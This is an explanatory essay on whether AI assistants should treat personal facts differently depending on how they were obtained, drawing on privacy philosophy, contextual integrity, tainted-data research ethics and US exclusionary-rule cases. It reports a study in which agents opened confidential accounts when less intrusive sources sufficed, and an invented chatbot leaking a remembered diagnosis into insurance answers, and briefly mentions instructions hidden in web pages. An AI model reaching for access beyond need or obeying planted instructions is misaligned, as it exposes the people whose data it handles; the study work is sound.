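# Should an AI assistant treat personal information differently depending on how it was obtained?

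## What provenance is, and how personal information reaches an assistant

The provenance of a piece of information is the history of how someone obtained it and passed it on. Rules based on provenance are old. A judge may exclude a letter because the police took it unlawfully, even if the letter is accurate, and an editor may hesitate over a document because a burglar supplied it. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that use a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, now handle personal information from many places at once. Ethics, law, journalism and engineering all bear on whether they too should treat a fact about a person differently because of how someone obtained it.

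An invented case makes it concrete. A woman called Dana has a certain diagnosis, and an assistant may meet that fact in six ways:

- Dana tells the assistant herself.
- A newspaper prints an interview in which Dana talks about it.
- A court record mentions it, because it came up in a lawsuit.
- Someone breaks into a clinic's computers and posts the patient files online, Dana's among them.
- Dana's partner has a copy of her private messages, and the assistant reads the copy.
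- The assistant works it out from Dana's purchases.

The diagnosis is the same each time, but the acquisition differs. Acquisition is the act by which someone first got the information from the person or place that held it. Downstream use is anything anyone does with the information afterwards, such as reading, relying on, summarising, disclosing or storing it. The clinic's files are hacked material because an outsider with no right of access took them. They would be leaked material if a receptionist with a valid login had sent them to a website without permission.

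### The routes into a model

A language model produces an answer from its parameters, which are numbers set by training, and from its context window, which is the text in front of it at that moment. Training data shape the parameters. Search results, pasted files, connected accounts and saved memories arrive through the context window. The model can draw on both when it infers something.

Developers publish outlines of their training material under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a very large public copy of the web), private datasets from third parties, pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected from legal, government and document-sharing sites, conversations in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex where users' settings allow it, and synthetic text from earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026),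 which covers Claude Opus 5, has a similar list. Both companies say their crawlers don't bypass passwords or paywalls. This doesn't depend on how a page's publisher got the information, so a crawler could still collect the clinic's files once someone reposts them on an open document-sharing site. OpenAI also filters its data to reduce personal information, which might remove Dana's diagnosis wherever it came from.

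After training, the model has very little information about where a fact came from. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model does not necessarily store a personal fact as a separate record that can be looked up, and without a record there is no obvious place to attach a label of origin.

Web search gives the model more information about a source. According to *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, each result includes the page's address, title, content and date of last update. These are usually enough for a model to distinguish a newspaper from a court registry. No field records how the publisher obtained the information, so the model can learn that only if the page mentions it or the address reveals it. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can also write code that filters out irrelevant text before the results enter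 the context window. This filtering could remove a sentence explaining that some files came from a breach but keep a diagnosis taken from those files.

When people supply material to an assistant, the reliability of any label depends on the person who wrote it. Users paste text and attach files, and developers who build products on a model give it their own documents. Anthropic's *Search results* describes how a developer can give Claude text formatted as a search result and fill in the "source" and "title" fields themselves. A user who pastes in a page from the clinic's files can label it however they like or leave it unlabeled.

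Knowing which connected account a file came from does not show how the user obtained the information in it, although connected accounts look more reliable because the user has signed in to a real service. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains how users link services such as Google Drive or Slack so that the assistant can search them. If Dana's partner links a drive that contains the copy of her messages, the assistant can identify the account but cannot tell from this whether Dana sent the partner those messages or the partner took them from her phone without asking. According to the same page, ChatGPT may save such information to memory, unless the connected source restricts that, and may use it when composing web searches. On consumer plans, OpenAI may also train on it if the user's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on.

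Memory here is a store of information from earlier conversations that the program puts back into the context window later. KC and colleagues distinguish it from what a model memorises in training, because users can inspect and delete only the stored information. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual plans. Products differ in how much they preserve about where a memory came from. OpenAI warns users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, so a note about Dana can remain after the conversation that would explain it is gone. But Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) quotes OpenAI release notes according to which ChatGPT now lists a past chat as a source when it uses that chat in an answer.

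Researchers who build memory for agents (assistants that work through many steps on their own) regard the loss of a memory's origin as a known defect. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) attributes it to storing memories as flat text, which obscures where an item came from and how much authority it has as a statement of fact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes attaching the source, time, supporting evidence and later changes to each memory when it is written. Without these details, a later check can examine only the memory's content.

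A fact can be inferred even if no one has stated it anywhere. Data brokers already rely on inference. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes brokers who combine public documents, such as marriage records, with social media profiles, and it describes inferences that reveal traits the data do not directly show. An assistant with Dana's purchase history could likewise infer the diagnosis. It might be able to cite the purchases as its grounds, but it would have no earlier statement of the diagnosis to trace.

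An inference can also pass from one system to another without a record of where it came from. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who mentions a fear of relapse to a chatbot with its memory feature on. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. In this example, the law allows the applicant not to declare the old diagnosis, and the chatbot's draft answers never mention cancer. They do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. That software has never had access to the chatbot, so the only source it has on record is the form the applicant submitted.

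### Abrams's sorting of data by origin

In 2014, Martin Abrams proposed what is now the best-known scheme for classifying personal data by origin. Abrams objected that privacy rules were built on the assumption that organisations mostly collect data from people who are at least partly aware of it, when more and more data are created without that awareness. The table lists the scheme's four categories, following the version in the OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, with Dana's case added.

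| Category | Examples | The person's awareness | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | Registrations, survey answers, social media posts, court and health records | High | Her own statement, the interview, the court record |
| Observed | Website cookies, loyalty cards, car sensors, faces on security cameras | Medium to low | Purchases that a loyalty card logs |
| Derived | Credit ratios, average purchase per visit | Medium to low | Her average monthly spending at a pharmacy |
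| Inferred | Fraud scores, estimated risk of a disease | Low | The diagnosis, as a guess from the purchases |

Derived data comes from simple arithmetic or classification, while inferred data comes from statistical prediction. The OECD combines the two in its scheme and adds a category for acquired data, which an organisation gets from third parties such as data brokers or open government sites. "Derived information" is a broader term that covers anything someone concludes or finds with the help of other information.

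Awareness is weaker than consent, since a litigant knows that the court has a record but may have had no say in it. The scheme also classifies data by how they originated, so theft doesn't change the category. The clinic's file on Dana was provided data before the break-in and still is. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) covers stolen data because it sorts data by how an adversary gains access to them. Besides published, observable and re-purposed data, it has a residual class for data the adversary "was not intended to have access to", obtained through hacking, wiretapping, blackmail or the black market. The partner's copy of the messages best fits "incidental data", a category in *A Categorization of Transparency-Enhancing Technologies* (2015) for data about a person that other people disclose.

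### What provenance is not

*From Agent Traces to Trust* adopts a principle from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards: provenance links an item to the entities, activities and agents that produced it. For the clinic's file, the entities would be the doctor's note and the stolen copy. The activities would be writing the note, breaking in and posting the copy online. The agents would be the doctor, the hacker and whoever posted the copy. Four other properties of the file are easy to confuse with this history.

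Provenance is different from truth. A stolen file can be accurate, and Dana can be wrong about her own diagnosis. Provenance is often evidence of truth, since a clinic's file is a better guide to someone's health than a shopping basket, but whether a source is reliable is a different question from whether someone wronged Dana in getting the information.

Sensitivity is another. A diagnosis is health information in all six cases, so its sensitivity cannot be what separates them.

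Public availability is also distinct from provenance. Both the newspaper interview and the hacked file may be easy to find online. The OECD therefore treats how data originate as separate from how identifiable they are and whether they are in the personal, private or public domain.

The last is the authority of an instruction. Developers also care where text comes from because its source helps determine whether a model should follow the instructions in it. An instruction hidden in a web page to forward Dana's file has no authority, even if the site's publisher is honest. Dana's partner, as the user, does have the authority to give the assistant tasks, but that doesn't establish how the partner got the messages.

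### Provenance rules and content rules

Under a provenance rule, the way someone obtained a fact can change how an assistant should treat it, even when the fact, the user and the purpose stay the same. A content rule depends only on what the information is and what harm its use may do.

Both kinds of rule are already in use. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs to memory by default. This is a content rule because it gives the same answer for Dana whether the information came from the interview or the hacked file. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not remember health details unless the user explicitly asks. This is also a content rule, because the exception depends on the user's request, which the test holds fixed. OpenAI's allowance for connected sources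 that restrict memory is a provenance rule, since ChatGPT may be free to remember a fact the user types but not the same fact from a restricted source.

European law applies a provenance rule to data portability, the right to take one's data from one service to another. The OECD reports that the EU's data protection authorities interpret this right as covering data that a person volunteered or a service observed, but not data the service derived. Under that reading, Dana could take her diagnosis with her if she had entered it in a pharmacy's registration form, but not if the pharmacy had guessed it from her purchases.

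The test needs care, because changing how information was acquired tends to change other things too. A rule that weighs harm is still a content rule, but it may permit an assistant to repeat what Dana said in the interview and not what is in her messages, simply because thousands of people have read the interview and one more reader makes little difference. A fairer comparison is between the court record and the hacked file, assuming both are equally easy to find and equally widely read.

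In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) built something close to this test for agents. Each of their 55 invented tasks lacks one personal detail, such as the arrival terminal for an airport pickup, which the agent can get by asking the user, consulting a public page or opening a confidential account. All three give the same answer. Across five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), agents opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs, and in 45% when the user could not reply. An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the rate by about 1 percentage point. Labels marking each source's intrusiveness lowered it by 7 points, and the instruction and labels together lowered it by 15.

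The experiment departs from the pure test because the confidential account also exposes unrelated details, such as passport data, so a content rule against needless exposure would favour the other sources too. The accounts also belonged to the user, so nothing had been stolen. The results do show that these models often passed over a less intrusive route when one was available, and that they responded more to a label on the source than to a general request for discretion.

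### What "treat differently" can mean

Suppose a provenance rule counts against the clinic's hacked files. It could still require any of several things of the assistant:

- Refuse to fetch. The assistant does not open the files or follow the link. Developers can already impose a crude version of this, since Anthropic's search tool accepts a list of blocked sites.
- Refuse to rely on. The assistant leaves the diagnosis out of its reasoning, for instance when an employer asks whether Dana would suit a night shift.
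- Refuse to disclose. It does not tell the user what the diagnosis is.
- Refuse to transform. It will not translate, summarise or sort the files, even for a user who already has them.
- Warn. It does the task and tells the user that the material appears to come from a break-in.
- Attribute. It gives the origin along with the fact, so that the user can judge both.
- Keep no record. It uses the fact in the present conversation and saves nothing to memory.

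An assistant can do some of these without the others. Translating a file for someone who has already read it may disclose nothing new to that person. An assistant can also keep silent about a diagnosis and still let it influence its advice, as the chatbot in the insurance example did without writing the word "cancer". An instruction not to "use" hacked material therefore leaves most of the decision open. Timing also limits the choice. Biéchy and colleagues measured what agents chose to open, but once a file is in the context window, the assistant can no longer refuse to fetch it.

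## Whether a wrongful acquisition changes what may be done with the fact afterwards

The clinic's hacked file and the court record give the same diagnosis, so a rule that treats them differently needs a justification that doesn't come from the diagnosis itself. The usual one is a short moral argument:

1. The acquisition wronged Dana.
2. Some principle carries that wrong over to people who use the fact later.
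3. So a later user has a reason not to use it.

The conclusion is deliberately weak because other reasons can outweigh it, such as a paramedic's need to know what drugs Dana takes. Premise 2 also needs its own support, because even if the hacker wronged Dana badly, a stranger who comes across the file a year later has done nothing to her.

### Whether the acquisition wronged Dana

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 article *The right to privacy* opens with an imagined case in which police admit to using an X-ray device to watch a man called Smith through the walls of his house. In another of Thomson's cases, the owner of a picture keeps it hidden. *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property* (Lever, 2011) explains that looking at the picture without permission is wrong because owning a thing includes a right to withhold it from view. Thomson concludes that there is no separate right to privacy,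 and that what people call privacy is a collection of other rights, mainly over property and one's own body.

*Thomson on privacy*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes by Michael Green, distinguishes two kinds of right concerning information. The first is a right that others not take certain steps to find out a fact, such as spying, torture or pointing an X-ray device at a house. The second is a right that others not use a fact in certain ways, such as repeating it after promising not to.

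Thomson's account explains the hacker's wrong to the clinic more easily than the hacker's wrong to Dana. The clinic owns the computers, so the break-in violated its property rights. But the hacker never promised Dana confidentiality; the clinic did.

Andrei Marmor's *What Is the Right to Privacy?* (2015) handles the case better. For Marmor, the right protects a person's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others, which requires that they can roughly predict who will learn what from the things they do. Someone violates the right by manipulating the conditions that allow such predictions, without adequate justification, so that an act reveals something to more people than it should have. Dana told her doctor about her symptoms assuming that only the clinic's staff would know. Because of the break-in, anyone with an internet connection can now find out what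 she said. The same reasoning covers the partner's copy of her messages if the partner took them from her phone, but not if Dana sent them.

Marmor agrees with Thomson that a violation is mostly about how someone obtained the information, and he treats fear of misuse as a separate concern. In his example, a shop does nothing wrong by having your credit card number, as long as it charges only what you owe. Marmor thinks medical records are strictly protected largely because people fear that employers and insurers could use them against them. On this account, the hacker's violation is complete before anyone uses the diagnosis, and an employer who later rejects Dana because of it does her a different wrong. That makes premise 1 easy to accept, but premise 2 does not follow from it.

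Thomson does not supply premise 2 either. In one of Thomson's examples, acquaintances exchange very personal gossip about someone. If they learned everything without violating a right and broke no confidence in telling it, Thomson thinks the gossip violates no right. This leaves open what they may do with facts that somebody learned wrongly. Green explicitly assumes that Thomson would forbid using such facts. Green also notes that Thomson thinks the public interest in a free press outweighs most complaints about publication, and suggests that the same interest might sometimes outweigh the rights a wrongful acquisition violates.

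Some lawyers would tie the use of information directly to how it was acquired. *Trafficking in Stolen Information*, a law review article, proposes that courts restrict speech if, and only if, a privacy violation such as a physical intrusion or a breach of confidence led to it. Because that link alone would decide whether speech is restricted, the reason for giving it so much weight matters a good deal.

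### Three principles that might carry the wrong forward

One possible principle is that using the fact continues the violation. If Marmor is right about what the hacker took from Dana, she loses more of it each time her diagnosis reaches an audience she didn't choose. The hacker exposed the diagnosis to anyone who found the website, and an assistant that passes it to her employer adds another such audience.

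The main objection is that nobody can hand back a known fact. Keeping a stolen bicycle continues the theft because the owner is still without it and the keeper could return it. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) points out that information, by contrast, is generally non-rivalrous, meaning that one person can have and use it without preventing others from doing so. Dana still knows her diagnosis, and nothing a later user does will make the hacker forget it.

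Rumbold and Wilson (2018) have a good reply in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, though they wrote it for a different problem. Suppose someone accidentally leaves a private picture where a visitor cannot help seeing it. The visitor can't fulfil the duty not to look, so that duty lapses, but they can still avoid describing the picture to others, so that duty remains. Likewise, an assistant with the clinic's file in its context window can't undo having read it, but it can decline to disclose the diagnosis or save it to memory.

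This reply works less well when the assistant relies on the fact without disclosing it. If an employer asks whether Dana would suit a night shift and the diagnosis influences the assistant's answer, no new person learns the fact. Dana may lose the job, but by Marmor's reasoning that is a misuse of information, not a further loss of privacy.

When ten thousand people have already seen the file, one more reader sometimes makes no difference, as a critic can also point out. But part of what Marmor wants to protect is the ability to show different sides of oneself to different people, and one employer can matter more to Dana than ten thousand strangers. An assistant also applies the same rule to everyone who asks, so a permissive rule could give anyone the contents of a file that few people would ever find on their own.

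Another argument against using stolen information is that it rewards the thief and encourages others to steal, which is also a reason courts give for excluding evidence. But most uses don't benefit the thief. A hacker who wanted a ransom from the clinic gains nothing when somebody asks an assistant to translate a page of the files a year later.

The reply is to consider the general practice instead of the single act. If a popular assistant will reliably find, translate and sort stolen files, those files become more valuable to anyone planning a theft. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that probably holds for some thieves and not others. Someone who steals records to humiliate people wants them read, while someone who steals card numbers to spend money on them would prefer that nobody else looked. The principle also protects future victims more than it protects Dana, so it gives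 a reason against using her file but doesn't really show that the wrong done to her carries over to later uses.

The third principle is that people should not benefit from injustice, even if they had no part in it. Suppose an insurer finds Dana's file online and refuses to insure her. The insurer did not break into the clinic, but it benefits from the break-in in a way that harms Dana.

A natural objection to ignoring a wrongfully acquired fact is that using it may do good. A paramedic could use the hacked file to avoid giving Dana a dangerous drug. A doctor could notice from the files that the clinic has misdiagnosed hundreds of people. Refusing to look would not undo the break-in, and it would leave more people worse off.

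A defender can answer that people who benefit from a wrong may owe something other than refusing the benefit. Mainz discusses a model from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thinks a person's right to property depends on the property's history. In Nozick's view, people who hold goods because of a past injustice should return them or at least compensate those whom the injustice left worse off. Nobody can return a fact, but people can avoid using it against its subject and sometimes use it to help her. The principle then counts heavily against the insurer and hardly at all against the paramedic. A content rule that weighed harm to Dana would lead to much the same conclusions, regardless of the break-in.

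The idea that using a wrongfully acquired fact continues the original violation gives Dana the clearest complaint of her own. That complaint is strongest against disclosing the fact to new people or storing it where they might find it, and much weaker against translating the file for somebody who has already read it.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the best-known attempt to build the conditions of sharing into the definition of privacy. Researchers now use it to test language models as well as to analyse privacy policies. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is any passage of information from one party to another. Secrecy is not the aim. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as health care,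 education or friendship. A complete norm specifies five parameters, shown here for Dana's visit to her doctor:

- The subject is the person the information is about, Dana.
- The sender is Dana, acting as a patient.
- The recipient is the doctor.
- The information type is symptoms and, later, a diagnosis.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, in this case confidence.

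The last parameter is the least familiar. Nissenbaum illustrates it with a video camera in a public place. People there can see which passers-by are looking at them, but not who is watching through the camera. The camera therefore removes a condition of reciprocity even though, as its defenders say, any passer-by could see the same people.

Dana's six routes differ mostly in this parameter, as the table shows.

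| Route | How the information first travelled | Condition on that flow | If an assistant passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own statement | Dana to the assistant | To get help | A new recipient, whom Dana may not have agreed to |
| Interview | Dana to a reporter, then to readers | Consent to publication | Much the same flow, with another reader |
| Court record | A party or witness to the court, then to visitors | Legal duty and open justice | The same record, but far easier to find |
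| Hacked file | Dana to the clinic, then to a hacker | Confidence, then theft | Another recipient outside the clinic |
| Private messages | Dana to a friend, then to her partner | Confidence, then unknown | Depends on how the partner got them |
| Inference | Dana to a shop, as purchases | Membership of a loyalty scheme | A diagnosis flows where only purchases did before |

Sharing personal information can need fresh review even when nobody stole it, as with court records. Nissenbaum and others compared paper records in courthouses with the same records online and found that location, search tools and links to other sources changed how much effort it took to get personal information out of them. The argument that public information is public wherever it appears overlooks this difference.

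"Was hacked" is harder to classify. Nissenbaum's lecture slides, *A Contextual Approach to Privacy* (2013), list "steal" and "coerce" as transmission principles alongside "consent", "buy" and "with a warrant". *Trojan Horse*, a critique of Nissenbaum's theory, instead defines transmission principles as social norms that govern the transfer of information. On that definition, a hack can only be a breach of such a norm, because no ordinary social norm prescribes breaking into clinics.

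Both uses make sense because the five parameters can describe how information flowed and also state the norm for how it should have flowed. The clinic's information flowed "by theft" when the norm was "in confidence", and that mismatch is the privacy violation. "Was hacked" is therefore a true description of the flow, and it becomes evidence of a breach once someone compares it with the norm.

An assistant usually finds the file after the theft, when the sender is a website and the condition is that anyone may download it. Considered alone, that flow contains no theft. There are two ways to take the theft into account. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) counts the description of how someone collected the information as part of its type, so the file would remain "a diagnosis taken by theft" wherever it went. The other way is to compare every later flow with the original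 one. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI companies that report users to the police. It compares each stage, from detection through staff review and referral to use in court, with the original conversation, so that a series of small changes cannot hide a large one.

Cheon and colleagues also hold that changing any one parameter creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. This helps Dana, because the website's open access does not excuse what an assistant does next. It also means that the hacker's wrong does not settle the matter by itself, because someone still has to show that the new flow is inappropriate.

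Nissenbaum would settle that by looking at the interests at stake, general values such as liberty and fairness, and the purposes of the context. In health care, this gives a decent case for premise 2. Patients who expect their records to circulate after a break-in may tell their doctors less, so a norm against passing on hacked records supports treatment. The case is much weaker for a hacked list of somebody's favourite films.

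The theory is also harder to apply where norms are new. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, accept that some flows have no governing norm, which can leave their appropriateness indeterminate. Cheon and colleagues say that norms for conversations with AI are not yet established, so they choose a protective starting point and defend it as a moral choice. Bailie and Gong add that the theory relies heavily on the transmission principle, which is often hard to identify because it lies in tacit understandings. Contextual integrity is useful for stating what is wrong with the use of Dana's file, but anyone who doubts that later users inherit a duty will still want an argument for the norm.

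### The view that provenance is only a proxy

The rival view is that only a fact's content and the consequences of using it matter. On this view, people feel uneasy about using hacked facts because such facts tend to be sensitive, little known and damaging. Once an assistant has taken sensitivity, audience and likely harm into account, it has no further reason to treat a fact differently because it was hacked.

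There are good reasons for this view. Suppose the clinic's file also shows that Dana once moved an appointment from Tuesday to Wednesday. The hacker obtained that fact in the same way as the diagnosis, but few people would care if an assistant repeated it. And if Dana's employer would fire her over the diagnosis, she has the same interest in keeping it from the employer whether it comes from the hacked file or the court record. Marmor also treats medical privacy as mostly protection against misuse, which fits this view.

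In Thomson's X-ray device example, a person who watches Smith through the walls and never tells anyone wrongs him, even if Smith never notices any harm. This supports premise 1, but it isn't a counterexample to the rival view, which is compatible with that premise. The dispute is about people who use the information later, and the rival view is stronger on that question.

A rule about consequences is harder to apply to what people want. Some patients talk about their diagnosis in newspapers, while others hide the same diagnosis from their families, and how the information came out is often the best evidence of what a patient wants. An assistant that finds the clinic's file cannot see what would happen to Dana if it repeated the contents, but it can tell that she probably told only her doctor. A supporter of the rival view could therefore use provenance as a rule of thumb. The two sides would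 still disagree about what to do when better evidence turns up. If Dana had since discussed the diagnosis on television, a supporter of the rival view would stop caring about the hack at once, while someone who thinks that using stolen information rewards thieves would still have some reason not to open the file.

Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive categories of data, such as health. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that inference undermines this protection, since AI can sometimes derive sensitive information from data outside those categories. Under a content rule that restricted only health data, for example, an assistant might still be allowed to infer Dana's diagnosis from her purchases. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also criticize data brokers and AI companies for defending their collection by calling the data "publicly available", as if that settled the question.

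### Inference without a wrongful acquisition

In 2014 the Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, the app scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed distressed. It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It took the app offline nine days after launch, following a petition and a great deal of anger.

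Nobody hacked anything, so if Radar wronged people, premise 1 cannot explain how. Rumbold and Wilson use the case to argue for a privacy right that extends to some public information. They argue that people waive rights only intentionally, against Thomson's view that someone who leaves a picture lying around, even by accident, has waived the right that others not look at it. If you receive an intimate email meant for someone else, the sender's mistake doesn't entitle you to read or forward it.

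Rumbold and Wilson then extend this to inference. Annabel, an invented actress, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realising that specialists can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. Brian, a researcher, works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish the DNA but not the disorder. He may publish her eye colour, because he has no reason to think she would want to hide it. Their rule covers information that someone has reason to believe was once private and that its subject would have wanted to keep private.

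A drawback of this view is that a lot of ordinary thinking would count as infringing people's rights. Rumbold and Wilson say that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right simply by trying to work it out. But they add that nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing, and that an infringement can be justified overall, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

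Mainz rejects the view. Under Mainz's Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, not realising that this reveals kidney failure, and Tom draws the conclusion. Each step was legitimate, so Mainz finds it difficult to see how the result could be illegitimate. Mainz adds that if the inference itself violated Smith's right, merely having a thought could violate a right, which many philosophers deny.

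That last point supports Tom more than it supports Brian, because going to the newspapers is an act, not a thought. To defend Brian, Mainz has to rely on a stronger claim, that people who waive their privacy over some information also waive it over everything that follows from it. But few people know everything that follows from what they say. Lever gives a real case in which someone rightfully held private material but still could not do as they liked with it. Joyce Maynard owned letters that the novelist J. D. Salinger had written to her. Salinger could not stop her selling them, but he persuaded a court that no one should publish their contents without his permission. He made his legal claim as an author, though Lever argues that he wanted to protect his privacy.

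The two positions give different answers about Dana's purchases. Mainz would let an assistant infer the diagnosis if it obtained the purchase history legitimately. Rumbold and Wilson would object, since Dana used a loyalty card to get discounts and an assistant has good reason to think she would want her medical history kept private. Both positions still depend on the history of the information, because Mainz asks whether each step was legitimate and Rumbold and Wilson ask what Dana meant to reveal. If Rumbold and Wilson are right, a provenance rule that covers only theft is too narrow, because it would protect the diagnosis in the clinic's file but not the same diagnosis when an assistant infers it. As for inferences from stolen data, Mainz says the principle does not settle whether they are permissible.

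Both sides also assume that the inference is correct, but it may be wrong. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a well-known study that paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and trained a model to predict the results from the colours in their social media photos. They doubt that this captures what a clinician means by depression. If an assistant wrongly infers from Dana's shopping that she is ill, no one has discovered a private fact, but an employer who believes the inference may treat her as badly as if it were true.

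### Research on tainted data

Scientists have argued about premise 2 for decades, because some of their data come from terrible acts. In 1942 and 1943, Nazi doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in ice water to study hypothermia, and dozens died. Kristine Moe (1984), in *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?*, reported that later researchers had used the results because no ethical experiment could reproduce them. Moe would allow this if the data were clearly valid, no other source existed, lives were at stake, and nobody implied approval of the methods.

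The case separates the three bridging principles fairly well. Citing the data decades later neither rewards the doctors nor reveals anything private about a named prisoner to a new audience. The remaining objection is that scientists should not benefit from such a crime, and the usual reply is that refusing the data would help no one.

Robert Berger's *Nazi Science* (1990) then cast doubt on the benefit of using the data. Berger reviewed the experiments and found inconsistent reports, no orderly protocol, and evidence that the project's director had falsified results. He concluded that scientists should reject the data on scientific grounds alone. This weakens the case for using the data, but because his objection is to their quality, it doesn't show whether using sound data with the same history would be wrong. It does show that provenance can bear on whether data are accurate, since the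 director's dishonesty was one of Berger's reasons for distrusting the results.

Hacked datasets are a better test, because the data are often accurate, the victims are alive and thieves are still at work. Computer scientists, for example, study stolen password lists to learn how people choose passwords. *Ethical Issues in Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin* (Thomas et al., 2017) examined more than 20 papers based on such material. It found that they dealt with the ethical problems inconsistently and sometimes not at all, that few recorded approval from an ethics board, and that many failed to identify the benefits that might have justified the work. *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (Boustead and Herr, 2020) raised the issue for political scientists.

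Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Ethical Requirements for Responsible Research with Hacked Data*, would permit such research if researchers show, among other things, that conventional data could not answer the question, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that an ethics board has reviewed the project. The origin of the data thus raises the standard a use must meet, which is about as much as the three-step argument can support. A study of password habits could meet that standard with a stolen list if the researchers had removed every name, but an employer looking up Dana in the clinic's files could not.

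## Why courts exclude wrongly obtained evidence, and whether the reasons apply to an assistant

For more than a century, judges have had to decide whether to exclude accurate evidence because of how it was obtained. The best-known answer is the American exclusionary rule, which generally bars prosecutors in a criminal trial from using what the police found through an unconstitutional search. This is a provenance rule, because whether a letter is admissible can depend on whether the officer who took it had a valid warrant when one was required. Judges have defended exclusion as a way to deter police misconduct, protect the integrity of the court, keep out unreliable evidence and vindicate the rights of the person the police wronged. An assistant could give any of these reasons for refusing to use the clinic's hacked file, but each rests on assumptions about courts that may not hold for an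 assistant.

### From Weeks to Mapp

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it doesn't specify what a court should do with evidence obtained through them. The Supreme Court first gave a firm answer in a case about lottery tickets. Police in Kansas City entered the home of a man named Weeks, using a key a neighbour had told them about, and took papers from his room. They returned later that day with a federal marshal, who took letters from a drawer. They had no warrant for either search. Weeks asked for his property back before the trial, but the judge let the prosecutors keep whatever was relevant to the charge.

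In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Weeks's conviction because a federal marshal had taken his private letters without a warrant and prosecutors had used them as evidence. If officials could do this, the Court reasoned, the Fourth Amendment "might as well be stricken from the Constitution". The decision didn't cover what local police had taken on their own, because the Court then applied the Amendment only to the federal government. The ruling also closely resembled an order to return stolen goods, so courts needed a different justification once they extended exclusion from the papers themselves to what officials had learned from them.

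For decades afterwards, state courts could choose whether to exclude such evidence. In 1957, police in Cleveland went to the home of a woman named Mapp, looking for someone they wanted to question about a bombing. She refused to let them in without a warrant. Three hours later they forced a door, held up a paper they claimed was a warrant, and handcuffed her after she grabbed it. They searched the whole flat, including her child's bedroom, and found books and pictures that were illegal to possess under Ohio's obscenity law. The prosecution never produced a warrant. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed her conviction and required state courts to exclude evidence from unconstitutional searches too.

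Even after *Mapp*, the rule never covered every use of such evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984) lists several limits. Defendants can object only if the search violated their own rights. Suppose police unlawfully search Dana's flat and find a letter that incriminates both her and a brother who lives elsewhere. The prosecution can't use the letter to prove its case against Dana, but it can use it against her brother. If Dana testifies, the prosecution may also use the letter to contradict her. In a civil case, the Court has also let the federal government use evidence that state officers had seized illegally.

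### Exclusion as a deterrent

From the 1970s, the U.S. Supreme Court increasingly treated exclusion as a way to change police behaviour. *United States v. Calandra* (1974) concerned a man whose office federal agents had searched unlawfully. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, wanted to question him about what the agents had found. His lawyer argued that every question based on the search was a new intrusion into his privacy. This is close to the idea behind Dana's clearest complaint in the moral argument, that using a wrongfully acquired fact continues the original violation.

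The Court rejected it, reasoning that the search was the entire constitutional wrong and that later questions "work no new Fourth Amendment wrong". Excluding the evidence was therefore a choice of remedy, and the main purpose of that remedy was to deter future unlawful searches. The Court thought that keeping the evidence from grand juries would obstruct their investigations and add very little deterrence, because prosecutors already couldn't use it to convict the victim of the search. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the judges who created the rule had cared mainly about keeping courts out of "partnership in official lawlessness" and assuring the public that the government wouldn't profit from it.

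Ten years later, *Leon* created the good-faith exception. Police in Burbank, California, had found drugs while searching under a warrant a judge had approved, but other judges later decided that the warrant application hadn't given adequate grounds for a search. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence. An officer who reasonably relies on a judge's approval has done what the law requires, so excluding the evidence would give that officer no reason to act differently next time.

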